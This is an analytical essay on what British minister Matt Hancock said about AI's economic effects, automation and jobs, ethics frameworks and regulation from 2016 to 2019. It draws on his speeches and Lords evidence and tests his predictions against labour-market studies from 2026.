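# Matt Hancock on the risks and opportunities of artificial intelligence, 2016 to 2019

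## Hancock's offices and the record of what he said about AI

Matt Hancock is a British politician who was the MP for West Suffolk from 2010 to 2024, for most of that time as a Conservative. Many people know him only as Health Secretary during the Covid-19 pandemic. Between 2016 and 2019, in four successive government posts, he spoke regularly about what artificial intelligence (AI) would do for growth and jobs, which ethical rules it needed, how the public might come to trust it and how far the state should regulate it. The British government was then writing its first AI policies, and Hancock helped to make several of them.

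Hancock worked in technology before he entered politics. According to the government's biography, *The Rt Hon Matt Hancock*, he had earlier worked for his family's business, as an economist at the Bank of England, and in the office of the Shadow Chancellor. The family business was a software firm, and in *My vision for a more tech-driven NHS*, Hancock (2018) recalled that his first task there was to fix the Millennium Bug, the fault that threatened older computers when the year changed to 2000.

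### Four posts and their powers

Hancock was Minister for the Cabinet Office from 8 May 2015 to 14 July 2016, according to UK Parliament's official list of his posts, *Matt Hancock*. The job put him in charge of the Government Digital Service, the team that builds the state's online services, and his influence over AI lay mainly in the government's own use of data. In *Data Science Ethical Framework launch* (May 2016), he presented guidance for civil servants who work with data. A month later, in *National Digital Conference 2016*, he explained how he meant to reform public services with the £450 million that the Treasury had given the Digital Service. Between these two speeches he gave a more ambitious one, the Keith Joseph Memorial Lecture to the Centre for Policy Studies, a Conservative think tank. The lecture, published as *2016 Speech on Technology and Innovation*, made his fullest case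 that new technology would raise living standards without ending work.

On 15 July 2016 Hancock became Minister of State for Digital at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), a post below Cabinet rank. The department added "Digital" to the front of its name a year later but kept the abbreviation. His brief covered broadband, broadcasting, the creative industries, cyber security and the technology industry, and AI was a small part of it. In *The Foothills of the Digital Age*, Hancock (2017) discussed all seven "pillars" of the government's Digital Strategy, from fibre cables to data protection, and mentioned AI once, in a sentence about help for entrepreneurs.

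Hancock shared responsibility for AI with other departments. In December 2017 he told a House of Lords committee that DCMS led on the AI sector, while the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) led on the use of AI in the wider economy. According to the transcript published by UK Parliament, he said much of his job was "working laterally across Whitehall", with the transport department on driverless cars and the health department on data. He could coordinate with other departments and persuade them, but they kept their own powers.

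Hancock spoke about AI to varied audiences in these eighteen months. DataIQ, a trade publication, reported his remarks at CogX, a London AI event, in June 2017. *Matt Hancock's speech on technology at the Margaret Thatcher Conference on Security*, given later that month, covered jobs and rules for the internet. In October he addressed a parliamentary group alongside Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum. That speech, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, took its title from Schwab's name for the economic change brought by AI, robotics and connectivity. In the week of the Lords hearing Hancock also spoke at a conference on AI ethics held by techUK, the industry's trade body, and Verdict recorded his remarks.

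Theresa May promoted Hancock to Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport on 8 January 2018. A senior civil servant told Anne McElvoy that May chose him "largely on the grounds that he understands technology" (*Anne McElvoy profiles Matt Hancock*). Computer Weekly's *An audience with Matt Hancock* (2018) described him as the first Cabinet minister with a digital background. He held the post for only six months, but they were his busiest on AI. In January he turned to regulation and ethics in *Matt Hancock's speech in Davos on Reimagining Policy-Making*. In April, in *Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal*, he announced an agreement with industry worth about £1 billion. In June he returned to jobs in *Matt Hancock speaking at the Future of Work Summit*. He also spoke that month at the opening of a cyber security centre in east London, a speech covered in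 Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Integral to Our Economy & Society, says DCMS Secretary of State* and ITPro's *AI will power Britain's post-Brexit boom, says Matt Hancock*.

On 9 July 2018 Hancock moved to Health and Social Care, where he stayed until 26 June 2021. He was no longer responsible for general AI policy, but he now oversaw the National Health Service (NHS), one of the largest potential customers for AI. That November, in his magazine article *Putting innovation at the forefront of healthcare* (2018), he praised a system at Moorfields Eye Hospital that reads eye scans and proposes referrals for more than 50 conditions. By March 2019 he was predicting that AI would become a "routine, everyday part of healthcare", as Digital Health's *Hancock says the 'tide of technology should be embraced'* (2019) reported. That summer, in the speech *Britain has a bright future if we seize the potential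 of innovation*, he introduced NHSX, a new unit that would set national technology policy and standards for the health service. But he gave the speech at the launch of a report on automation by Onward, a centre-right think tank, and most of it concerned work, skills and left-behind towns.

The main texts appear below in date order. The dates for the speeches of May 2016, June and October 2017 and July 2019 are the days the government published the texts.

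| Date | Post | Occasion | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2016 | Cabinet Office minister | Data Science Ethical Framework launch | Government use of data |
| 8 June 2016 | Cabinet Office minister | Keith Joseph lecture | Technology, jobs and living standards |
| June 2017 | Digital minister | CogX (press report) | AI, government and society |
| 27 June 2017 | Digital minister | Margaret Thatcher Conference on Security | Jobs; rules for the internet |
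| 16 October 2017 | Digital minister | Parliamentary group on the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Skills and digital infrastructure |
| 12 December 2017 | Digital minister | Lords AI Committee hearing | AI policy as a whole |
| December 2017 | Digital minister | techUK conference (press report) | Ethics and public leadership |
| January 2018 | Digital Secretary | World Economic Forum, Davos | Regulation and ethics |
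| 26 April 2018 | Digital Secretary | AI Sector Deal launch | Investment in the AI industry |
| 14 June 2018 | Digital Secretary | Future of Work Summit | Automation and employment |
| June 2018 | Digital Secretary | Cyber security centre opening (press reports) | AI and the economy after Brexit |
| 23 November 2018 | Health Secretary | New Statesman article | AI and patient data in the NHS |
| 3 July 2019 | Health Secretary | Onward report launch | Automation, retraining and regional inequality |

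### What "AI" meant to a minister in 2017

Most of the systems Hancock had in mind did one job each. When the Lords asked him for examples in government, he gave chatbots that answered residents' questions for local councils, and machine learning that spotted the abnormal patterns typical of fraud. Machine learning is software that works out its own rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. He expected more uses in traffic management, planning and healthcare, and he often brought up driverless cars. His department's explainer, *Unlocking the potential of Artificial Intelligence*, added medical diagnosis, speech recognition and translation. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, more than four years after he left the digital brief.

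These examples had data in common. "Ultimately AI is a big-data technology", he told the Lords, and on that view the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, already regulated the core of it. In his speeches he put more emphasis on AI's ability to learn. Infosecurity Magazine quoted him as saying at the cyber security centre that AI was revolutionary because "it learns itself and gets better every single day".

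People used the term AI loosely, and much of what they called AI did not learn. Three weeks before Hancock's hearing, the same Lords committee heard from Julian Huppert, who chaired an independent panel reviewing the health work of DeepMind, Google's AI company in London. DeepMind's best-known hospital product was Streams, an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. Huppert explained that it compared one blood measurement with an earlier one and raised an alert if the rise was large enough. "Comparing one number to another number is not really AI", he said. Hancock's early examples were somewhat loose too. At the May 2016 launch, he listed Apple's voice assistant Siri, Google's translation service and the automated supermarket till in a single sentence.

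### The Hall-Pesenti review and the Industrial Strategy

In March 2017 Hancock was asked in a written parliamentary question how the government was preparing for the effect of AI on the workplace. Hancock (2017), in *Employment*, replied that ministers had recently asked two experts to review AI as a contribution to the coming Industrial Strategy. The experts were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, and Jérôme Pesenti, who had led the development of IBM's Watson platform and was now running the technology arm of the drug-discovery company BenevolentAI. Their October 2017 report, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, made 18 recommendations to the government and others for expanding the industry. These included a council led by industry, more training for AI specialists, and "data trusts", agreed arrangements for organisations to share data safely for training AI. Ministers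 added an Office for AI, a joint team of civil servants from DCMS and BEIS.

The Industrial Strategy followed in November, after a year of consultation that drew more than 2,000 responses. It named four "grand challenges": AI and data, an ageing population, clean growth and the future of mobility. In its later reply to the Lords committee, the UK Government defined these as areas of "seismic global change" in which the country had to respond and lead. The strategy's four priorities for AI were to make Britain a global centre for the technology, help other industries use it to raise their productivity, lead the world in the safe and ethical use of data, and help workers gain the skills they needed.

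AI policy in Britain therefore began as a branch of economic policy. Hancock told the Lords that productivity was the strategy's underlying goal but that AI also had "huge potential social implications". The government was setting up a separate advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to consider them. Late in the hearing he said the strategy had no separate section for AI because AI underpinned everything, although the minister beside him had earlier described AI as one of its four headline challenges.

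### The Lords hearing of 12 December 2017

The House of Lords appointed its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 29 June 2017 to study AI's economic, ethical and social implications. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), came out the following April. Hancock gave evidence at the twentieth session, beside Lord Henley, who had been a junior minister at BEIS for about six weeks. Lord Clement-Jones chaired the session. Eleven members attended, including the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the film producer David Puttnam, the science writer Matt Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford.

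UK Parliament's *What should the government do about artificial intelligence?* (2017) listed likely questions in advance, so the ministers knew roughly what to expect. The questions covered the case for a separate AI strategy, the overlap between the new institutions, help for small firms, the labour market and the state of existing regulation. Clement-Jones opened by assuming that the two ministers had a "carefully rehearsed line" on who would answer what. Hancock cheerfully agreed that his reply was scripted, then added that day's news that the consultancy Oxford Insights had ranked Britain first in the world for readiness to adopt AI.

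Members soon went beyond the published list of questions, asking about American companies buying British start-ups, the market power of Silicon Valley, immigration after Brexit and autonomous weapons. Puttnam asked why Britain did not protect its companies as Germany and Japan did, and pressed the point twice more after Hancock's first reply. Giddens, asking about jobs, said in advance that he did not want to hear the "homilies" that employment was high and that new jobs had always appeared before. After Hancock and Henley had both answered, he told them that this time might be different and that the government should take that possibility seriously.

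The hearing is the best single source for Hancock's views because no speech put him under this kind of pressure. He also made admissions there. Asked whether the NHS had overcome its slowness to adopt new technology, he said, "I do not think we have solved it at all." But he was still speaking for the government. He said the question of autonomous weapons belonged to the Ministry of Defence and briefly gave the official position.

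### Speeches as evidence of a minister's views

British ministers must defend agreed policy in public whatever they privately think of it, and officials help draft what they read out. A written parliamentary answer, like Hancock's of March 2017, is almost entirely the department's wording. The text of the Davos speech is headed "check against delivery", which means it was prepared beforehand and Hancock may have said something slightly different. Even a signed article may contain much that a press office wrote.

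A phrase is more likely to be Hancock's own if he kept using it after moving to a new department with different officials. He said that we should "automate work and humanise jobs" in the Keith Joseph lecture and again a week later, when he was at the Cabinet Office. He used the phrase twice more in 2017 as digital minister, and again in December when Giddens pressed him. By contrast, he made his remark that today's pace of change is the slowest we will see in the rest of our lives in October 2017, April 2018 and June 2018, all while at DCMS, so it could as easily have been a speechwriter's favourite.

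Hancock repeatedly told a story about the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and said that one of their leaders in Nottinghamshire was his ancestor. He told it at the Cabinet Office, as digital minister, as Digital Secretary and again at the Onward launch, but apparently not in the health article.

The details of the story changed over time. In June 2016 the ringleader was Benjamin Hancock, whom dragoons arrested after a riot near Arnold in 1812. From 2017 he was Richard, who led a gang of 1,000 and ended up in Australia, and by 2019 he was "Great Uncle Richard". The story is therefore unreliable as family history, but it is good evidence of what Hancock himself liked to say, because a civil servant is unlikely to have supplied it.

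This test has limits, because political advisers can follow a minister from post to post and take their phrases with them, and a department can keep using a minister's words after he leaves. Margot James, who succeeded Hancock as digital minister, quoted his evidence to the Lords in a speech of her own (*Margot James' speech at the Government Innovation Conference*). The setting of a speech therefore matters too. As Health Secretary, Hancock had no departmental reason to talk about automation and struggling towns at a think tank in July 2019. That he did so suggests the subject still interested him a year after he had left the digital brief.

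Press reports record what Hancock said away from a prepared text, but they can include reporters' errors. The two accounts of his speech at the cyber security centre agree almost word for word where they overlap, so they are probably sound. The CogX report needs more care, because in it DataIQ wrote that Hancock had referred to a "National Living Wage" that would pay everyone a basic income, in work or not. The National Living Wage is a legal minimum rate of pay for people who have jobs, as Hancock himself said in other speeches. The reporter had probably confused the two, so the passage is not evidence that Hancock ever favoured a basic income.

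## Economic growth, automation and jobs

Hancock thought AI would raise growth more than earlier technologies had because it would keep improving after people had paid for it. He put this most simply on 26 April 2018, when he launched the AI Sector Deal at Imperial College London. Consumption, he said, is a one-off, because "once you've eaten the apple, you don't have the apple", while ordinary investment adds something lasting, such as a bridge. He argued that developing AI is "compound" because the owner keeps a system that learns and gets better.

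### Does AI compound?

Hancock's argument required compound growth, which learning alone does not guarantee. A system worth 100 that improves by 10 every year is worth 200 after ten years. If it improves by 10 per cent every year, it is worth about 259, and the gap keeps widening. But a system may gain less from each new batch of examples. Its growth compounds only if each improvement speeds up the next, for instance by attracting more users whose data then train it further.

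Hancock's explanation of AI's economic effects changed over time. In October 2017 he again contrasted AI with consumption and ordinary investment, but he grouped communication networks with AI, called the effects of both "exponential", and attributed them to the falling cost of storing and sending information. Cheaper information helps explain why digital services spread fast, but not why a machine should keep getting better. By June 2018 he had returned to learning as the reason, and said AI could have a bigger impact than almost any technology yet invented.

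In medicine, at least, the AI products then on sale did not learn in use. Hugh Harvey, a doctor who had run the regulatory department at the health app company Babylon, explained why in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. Regulators could approve a "frozen algorithm" whose accuracy they knew, but he thought nobody had found a way to regulate one that improved itself. A hospital that bought such a product therefore had a tool that did not improve with use, though the maker might later replace it with a better one.

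Hancock cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add between $3.5 trillion and $5 trillion of value in 19 industries. He gave no period for this and no figure for Britain's share, and the estimate was of potential value, not a forecast. He highlighted the £1 billion Sector Deal's new doctoral training places and 8,000 more computer science teachers, and he wanted more high-quality public data, which he called part of the country's infrastructure. These are sensible things for a government to pay for. Companies left to themselves tend to train too few specialists because they may lose the people they train to rivals.

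Two years earlier, in the Keith Joseph lecture, Hancock had addressed why productivity growth had slowed as the internet spread, a problem for anyone who expected digital technology to bring growth. The American economist Robert Gordon took the slowdown as a sign that the great inventions were over. Hancock argued that the measures were broken, because statisticians had designed GDP for an economy of cars and fridges. He gave the example of Citymapper, an app that might persuade a Londoner to walk home instead of taking the Tube. The walker would gain time, health and a pleasant evening, but GDP would fall by the price of the ticket. He also cited an American study that put the benefit of free internet products at 0.75 percentage points of growth a year.

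Hancock's Citymapper example conflicts with his later argument in the same lecture that people spend what technology saves them on other things. If they do, the money saved on the fare still counts towards GDP. He was probably right that the statistics miss real benefits, such as a pleasant walk. But he also said that the purpose of growth was better pay, which a benefit of that kind does not provide.

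### Selling British AI companies

At the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, Lord Puttnam asked Hancock whether he was concerned that large American technology companies were buying most of the promising AI start-ups. Puttnam gave ARM, the Cambridge chip designer, as an example of what Britain had already lost, and said it had grown entirely out of defence spending.

Hancock answered that "one person's sale is another person's investment". His priority was for Britain to lead the world in using and adapting AI. The Japanese group SoftBank had made one of the largest foreign investments in British history when it bought ARM. ARM was still expanding in Britain, and some of its founders could now put their money into new companies. He said Silicon Valley had built up its capital in the same way, but had started a generation earlier. He added that the British Business Bank, which the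 government had set up, backed about 40 per cent of the capital at some stages of the market.

Puttnam then asked why Britain did not use golden shares, which let a government block the sale of a company. Hancock said that Britain led the field partly because it welcomed foreign investment, and that this sometimes meant letting foreigners buy the equity.

Hancock's answer is good on jobs and skills, which can stay in Cambridge whoever owns the company, but less good on profits. A buyer who expects a start-up's technology to compound will pay something for that in advance, but if it grows more than both sides expected, the buyer keeps the extra profit. By Hancock's own account, AI's growth would be unlike that of earlier investments, so sellers were unusually likely to misjudge the price.

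### The lump of labour

Growth can also put people out of work. In the Keith Joseph lecture, Hancock began with the video rental chain Blockbuster, which had 60,000 employees at its height. Netflix, which overtook it, had 3,500. He said that the disruptor makes billions and the customers benefit, "but the disrupted lose their livelihoods". He accepted that the old jobs were often gone forever.

Hancock rejected the idea that work as a whole was running out. People had feared this in 1812, when his supposed ancestor rioted with the Luddites, and again in 1933, when John Maynard Keynes worried about "technological unemployment", job losses that come when machines replace labour faster than people find new uses for it. In 1963 Harold Wilson told the Labour conference that technology would bring mass redundancies. Hancock thought that in every downturn people blame the robots of the day for unemployment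 that has another cause, most recently the financial crisis. He cited work by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff showing that incomes take eight years on average to recover from a banking crisis, and Britain's had taken seven.

Hancock argued that people who saw only the job losses had fallen for the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Technology raises productivity and cuts costs, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and other people find work supplying them. More than a million people worked in British coal mines in the 1920s, including his great-grandfather. By 2016 the deep mines had closed, and employment was at a record high.

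Hancock expected many more jobs to disappear. He asked how long the country would keep its million call-centre jobs and 200,000 checkout operators, and he quoted the estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University that automation put 35 per cent of UK jobs at risk. Quoting it did not contradict his own view, because the estimate covers existing jobs and leaves out those that may replace them. He wanted to "automate work and humanise jobs", with machines taking over the mundane tasks and leaving people with more interesting ones.

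Hancock also argued that pessimists contradicted each other, because some thought innovation had stalled and others thought it was destroying jobs too fast. But both could be right, since a machine that is only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces puts that worker out of a job and adds very little to the country's output.

The number of jobs is not fixed, but that does not mean there will be enough of them. Suppose ten workers make 100 units of a product and sell them at £10 each. AI doubles each worker's output from 10 units to 20, and competition halves the price to £5. The number of workers needed then depends on how much more people buy.

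| Units sold at £5 | Workers needed | Buyers spend | Money for other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.5 | £750 | £250 more |
| 200 | 10 | £1,000 | No change |
| 300 | 15 | £1,500 | £500 less |

At 150 units the trade loses two and a half jobs, but its customers have £250 more to spend elsewhere. Each worker in the example brings in £100 of sales, so if other trades are similar, the £250 pays for two and a half jobs there and the total number of jobs returns to its original level. At 300 units the trade gains five jobs, but its customers spend £500 more on it and have to buy less of something else.

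Hancock's argument works in this example as long as people do the other work. If AI can do that too, the £250 buys more goods but creates few or no jobs. The price also has to fall. A company without competitors might keep charging £10 and sell the same 100 units with five workers, and its owners would keep the £500 that used to support the other five. Hancock acknowledged that a few giant platforms dominated many digital services, but he cited the economist William Nordhaus, who had suggested that innovators capture only 2 per cent of the social value of what they invent. If the same is true of AI, most of the saving will reach customers.

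Hancock said in 2016 that the gains from automation would not necessarily reach the people who lost their jobs, and insisted that government should support "the disrupted, as well as the disruptors". He thought the state could do less where losses were scattered and the workers had skills they could use elsewhere, but had to be ready to intervene where one industry dominated an area. His best example was Ford's plant in Southampton, which closed in 2012. The government helped the workers find new jobs, and by 2014 fewer than 2 per cent of them were out of work. But Southampton lost one factory while employers around it carried on as before. If software took over call-centre work, people all over the country would be looking for new jobs at once, and many of the nearest alternatives would be office jobs that software could also do.

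### Lord Giddens's objection

Lord Giddens argued that this was a different kind of change. He told the ministers that agriculture had once employed 60 per cent of the population and now employed 1 per cent, while manufacturing had fallen from 40 per cent to 8 or 9. Each time, workers had moved into another part of the economy. "We only have service occupations left", he said, and if machines took over a large number of those, it was not clear that workers would find other jobs as they had before.

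He had already mentioned an article on whether humans would go the way of the horse. Lord Henley replied that ostlers lost their jobs when the car came in but people went on keeping horses, and he thought the number of horses had gone up. This rather missed the point, because employers had used horses for their strength, and when engines supplied it more cheaply, nobody found other work for the horses.

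Hancock's own reply, in the transcript of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, was more careful. He said that whether or not the technology was materially different "does not change what we need to do now", which was to develop new jobs and give people the training to cope.

If one policy is best whatever happens, a minister can reasonably adopt it without settling what will happen, but retraining is best in only one of the two cases here. If AI behaves like earlier technologies and new work for people keeps appearing, retraining helps them reach it sooner. But if Giddens is right, and AI learns the new work about as quickly as people do, retraining prepares people for jobs that are about to disappear. The money would then do more good as income support, or in giving people a share of the profits from the machines. Hancock's reply therefore fails unless he can rule out the second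 case. He tried to do so by telling the committee that there are things "only humans will do", but that is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and Giddens had asked him to consider that it might be wrong.

Hancock has a better defence because he was talking about "now". In 2017 AI did little of the country's work, so a government could spend money on training, watch what happened, and change course later without losing much. But a government with that plan should know what evidence would make it change course. Hancock assured Giddens that ministers took the literature very seriously, but he didn't name any evidence that would change their approach.

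### From redeployment to left-behind towns

Hancock's slogan for the labour market in 2017 and 2018 was "redeployment not unemployment". Hancock also warned that the danger to jobs lay in failing to adopt new technology, crediting the point to the Royal Society of Arts in October 2017. This is plausible for a single company or country, since customers will go to a competitor that has adopted the technology. But it shows only that holding back alone is a mistake, and everyone may have good reason to adopt a technology that leaves many workers worse off.

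In June 2018 Hancock conceded more than he had conceded to Giddens six months earlier. He told the Future of Work Summit that technology improves productivity in the long term, but that "we live our lives in the short term" and a future job is no good to someone who has none now. He also pointed out that a country can take some of its gains as leisure. The average British working week had fallen from 39 hours in 1995 to 37.5. That is a drop of about 4 per cent in more than twenty years, so if hours kept falling at this rate, they would offset only a very slow loss of work.

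By July 2019 Hancock's main concern was where new jobs appeared. At the Onward launch he said that new technology on average "invariably creates more jobs than it disrupts", but that the new jobs are not always where people live and want to be. In 2016 he had treated concentrated job losses as something for government to deal with when a plant closed. He now described a lasting division between cities, which were growing younger and richer, and the towns and countryside around them, and he called it one of the causes of Brexit. He thought this was difficult for his own party because Conservatives encourage ambitious young people to get on, which often means leaving. He admitted that "we haven't done enough to make whole communities aspirational".

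Hancock supported a tax credit for retraining low-skilled workers, an idea from Onward that he called "incredibly powerful". He said companies already received tax credits for research and development, and asked why they shouldn't also receive them for retraining staff. He expected the jobs of the future to be complex, creative or caring, and his first example of complex work was writing code.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

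The best test of these predictions so far comes from American payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company, for a fixed set of firms together employing between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how far large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could do their tasks. They then compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

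They found no general loss of jobs. Employment rose by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been at the faster rate. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines came mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, and much less where they use it to help them do the task themselves.

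Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. Rising interest rates explain almost none of it, but education may explain a good deal. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9 points. Either something else was hurting graduates, or AI is best at what graduates learn at university, and the data cannot separate the two. A national survey also shows a gap of only about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP data for the same period.

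French researchers found a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022. Fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in Britain.

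In Canada, by contrast, employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI, according to Mehdi and Frenette's (2026) Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*. They could not tell whether recent trends came from AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States. Canadian businesses have been hiring less, but Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that this is also true regardless of exposure to AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reported that a later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the decline. A general slowdown would hurt young people most anyway, because they are the ones looking for a first job.

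So far Hancock has been right that AI would not quickly bring mass unemployment. The American figures show something like the process he described. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, growth in jobs less exposed to AI offset most of the losses in more exposed jobs, and total employment fell by only about 2 per cent. But employment in every older age group grew over the same period.

None of this answers Giddens's question about what happens once machines can do a large part of the work in services, because companies have not reached that point. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of it. At this stage, total employment could look much the same whether Giddens or Hancock was right.

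The evidence supports Hancock's remedies less well. He expected call-centre work to shrink and coding to grow, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues name both software engineering and customer service as fields where people fear for entry-level jobs. A worker who took his advice and retrained as a programmer might now be competing with AI for a first job. The tax credit he praised would reward companies for training existing staff, but the young people in the American and French studies are losing out because companies don't hire them.

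## Ethics, trust and regulation

Hancock's predictions about growth depended on people using AI, which he thought they would do only if they trusted it. When he launched the AI Sector Deal with industry in April 2018, he said that ethics and innovation should be "mutually reinforcing, not mutually exclusive". Good rules would reassure people, who would then share their data and buy AI products, giving companies the data and money to improve those products.

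Hugh Harvey, the doctor who explained frozen algorithms, had already told the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that people gave Facebook their data for free although they were "very aware" that it sold the data to advertisers. His evidence suggests that people will use a service even if they don't much trust the company behind it. But Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian for health and care, warned the committee that patients who did not know what was happening to their data might stop sharing it with the people who treated them.

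Hancock's argument is strongest in healthcare, because patients can do real damage by withholding their cooperation. It is weaker for software that sorts job applications, because the employer chooses the software and applicants have to accept it.

### Guidance for civil servants

Hancock first put the idea into practice in May 2016, when he launched the Cabinet Office's *Data Science Ethical Framework*. It was meant partly to give civil servants "the confidence to innovate with data". At the launch, Hancock said that data science needed a framework that protected privacy and reassured the public, but also that "the biggest risk would be to do nothing". One of his examples was using social media posts about sickness to predict where norovirus outbreaks would occur before laboratories reported them. Officials needed guidance on such uses because an early warning is useful, but some people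 will dislike the state studying what they post when they are ill.

Charles Raab, a political scientist at Edinburgh, and Roger Clarke, an Australian privacy consultant, wrote in *Inadequacies in the UK's Data Science Ethical Framework* (2016) that the guidance was so weak that it seemed designed to provide "a veneer of respectability". The framework never required officials to weigh a project's benefits against its harms and decide whether to go ahead. The fifth principle asked them to be as open as possible, but one version added "without putting your project at risk". The framework also directed officials to study public opinion to work out what they should do, although the public can approve of something that is wrong.

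The most serious of these faults is that the procedure has no step for deciding whether to stop a project. Some projects ought to be stopped, and a sceptical citizen has little reason to trust a procedure that cannot reject any. The omission follows from Hancock's remark at the launch, because if doing nothing is always the biggest risk, there is never a reason to stop a project.

Raab and Clarke also doubted that the Cabinet Office had consulted outsiders, but they were largely wrong. Open Policy Making's *Data dilemmas* (2016) describes roundtables with academics and civil society groups, public workshops, a survey and an online quiz. According to the Government Digital Service's *Updating the Data Science Ethical Framework* (2017), a team in Essex used the guidance to think about bias, and combined several sources of information because any one of them might leave some people out.

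The government replaced the framework in June 2018 with a Data Ethics Framework for the whole public sector. techUK listed most of the original principles in 2016, and the public sector news site UKAuthority listed the new ones. The two lists, roughly matched and slightly shortened, show what changed when set side by side.

| 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|
| Start with a clear user need and public benefit | Be clear about the user need and intended public benefit |
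| | Be aware of relevant law and codes of practice |
| Use the minimum intrusion necessary | Use data in proportion to the user need |
| Create robust data science models | Understand the limitations of data |
| | Use robust practices and work within your skillset |
| Be alert to public perceptions | |
| Be as open and accountable as possible | Make your work transparent and be accountable |
| Keep data secure | |
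| | Embed data use responsibly |

The new principles met two of Raab and Clarke's objections, at least on paper. They no longer included a separate principle on public perceptions, and the principle on openness no longer contained the words "as possible". The framework also came with a workbook in which teams recorded their ethical decisions. Hancock wrote in his foreword, as UKAuthority reported, that thinking carefully about data "can help us be better at innovating when we use it". This claim is more modest than the one about trust and easier to defend, because a team that asks who is missing from its data will probably build a better system, whether or not the public ever hears of it.

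### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The 2016 framework applied only to government. In June 2017 the British Academy and the Royal Society called for an independent body to oversee the use of data more widely. According to Research Professional News, Hancock agreed on BBC radio that "strong governance" was needed and backed a body that would advise ministers. His party had promised something similar in its manifesto, and the November Budget provided the money.

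Hancock compared the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority when he described it to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Britain had set up the Authority when fertility treatment and embryo research were raising hard moral questions, and he admired how it had led "the ethical thinking and public advocacy" as well as handling practical matters. He wanted the CDEI to bring together technical experts "who know what can be done" and ethicists "who understand what should be done". But he said its powers would be closer to those of the National Infrastructure Commission, which makes recommendations to the government and cannot carry them out.

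Hancock gave several reasons for this. The ICO already regulated data. Standards for sharing data had to keep up with the technology, and he thought they "become crusty" when regulators write them. Companies left to themselves might never agree on standards because each has its own interests, so a neutral body could bring them together.

He also said that companies did not want to settle moral questions alone. The engineers of a driverless car have to write down in advance the choice that a human driver makes, without spelling it out, when swerving in an emergency. Verdict reported that, at techUK's AI ethics conference that week, Hancock said developers of such cars had asked him for a framework to work to. He wanted the CDEI to provide "leadership of thought" and to propose changes to the rules "right across the board".

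These are good reasons for having an advisory body, but the fertility regulator is a poor model for one. It licenses clinics and can take a licence away. Patients who trust a clinic may be relying more on that power than on the quality of anyone's ethical thinking. Viscount Ridley also said at the hearing that fertility treatment is an industry, whereas AI is more like electricity, which is used everywhere. Hancock called this distinction "mission-critical". It supports his view that one body could not license all AI, but it also makes the CDEI less likely to win trust as the fertility regulator had.

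Hancock wanted the CDEI to promote AI as well as examine it. He told the Lords that its staff should be "public advocates of the benefits of this technology within reasonable bounds". Yet he had just said that the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, should not lead on ethics, partly because it took sponsorship from industry and worked directly for companies. The same concern applies, though less strongly, to a body whose job includes promoting AI to the public.

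The consultation on the CDEI opened in June 2018. Hancock's foreword to DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) repeated almost word for word what he had said in April about trust and the digital economy. His officials were more guarded in the main text, writing that ethical and innovative uses of data would "often" reinforce each other and that the CDEI might sometimes have to "clarify any trade-offs". Their wording is more accurate, because a good rule can still cost somebody money, as a rule against selling patients' records to advertisers does.

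### Existing regulators and the sandbox

At the end of the Lords hearing, Lord Hollick asked whether AI needed a specialist regulator. Hancock invited Lord Henley to answer first, but Henley replied, "On regulation? No", and Hancock took the question.

Hancock's answer was that the ICO would regulate the data on which AI depends, and each industry's regulator would deal with AI in that industry. This has clear advantages, since an aviation regulator already knows what makes an aircraft dangerous, while a new AI regulator would have to learn that as well as about hospitals and banks. But nobody routinely inspects how ordinary companies choose their staff. The ICO and the equality regulator can both act against a biased recruitment system, but only after somebody notices the bias.

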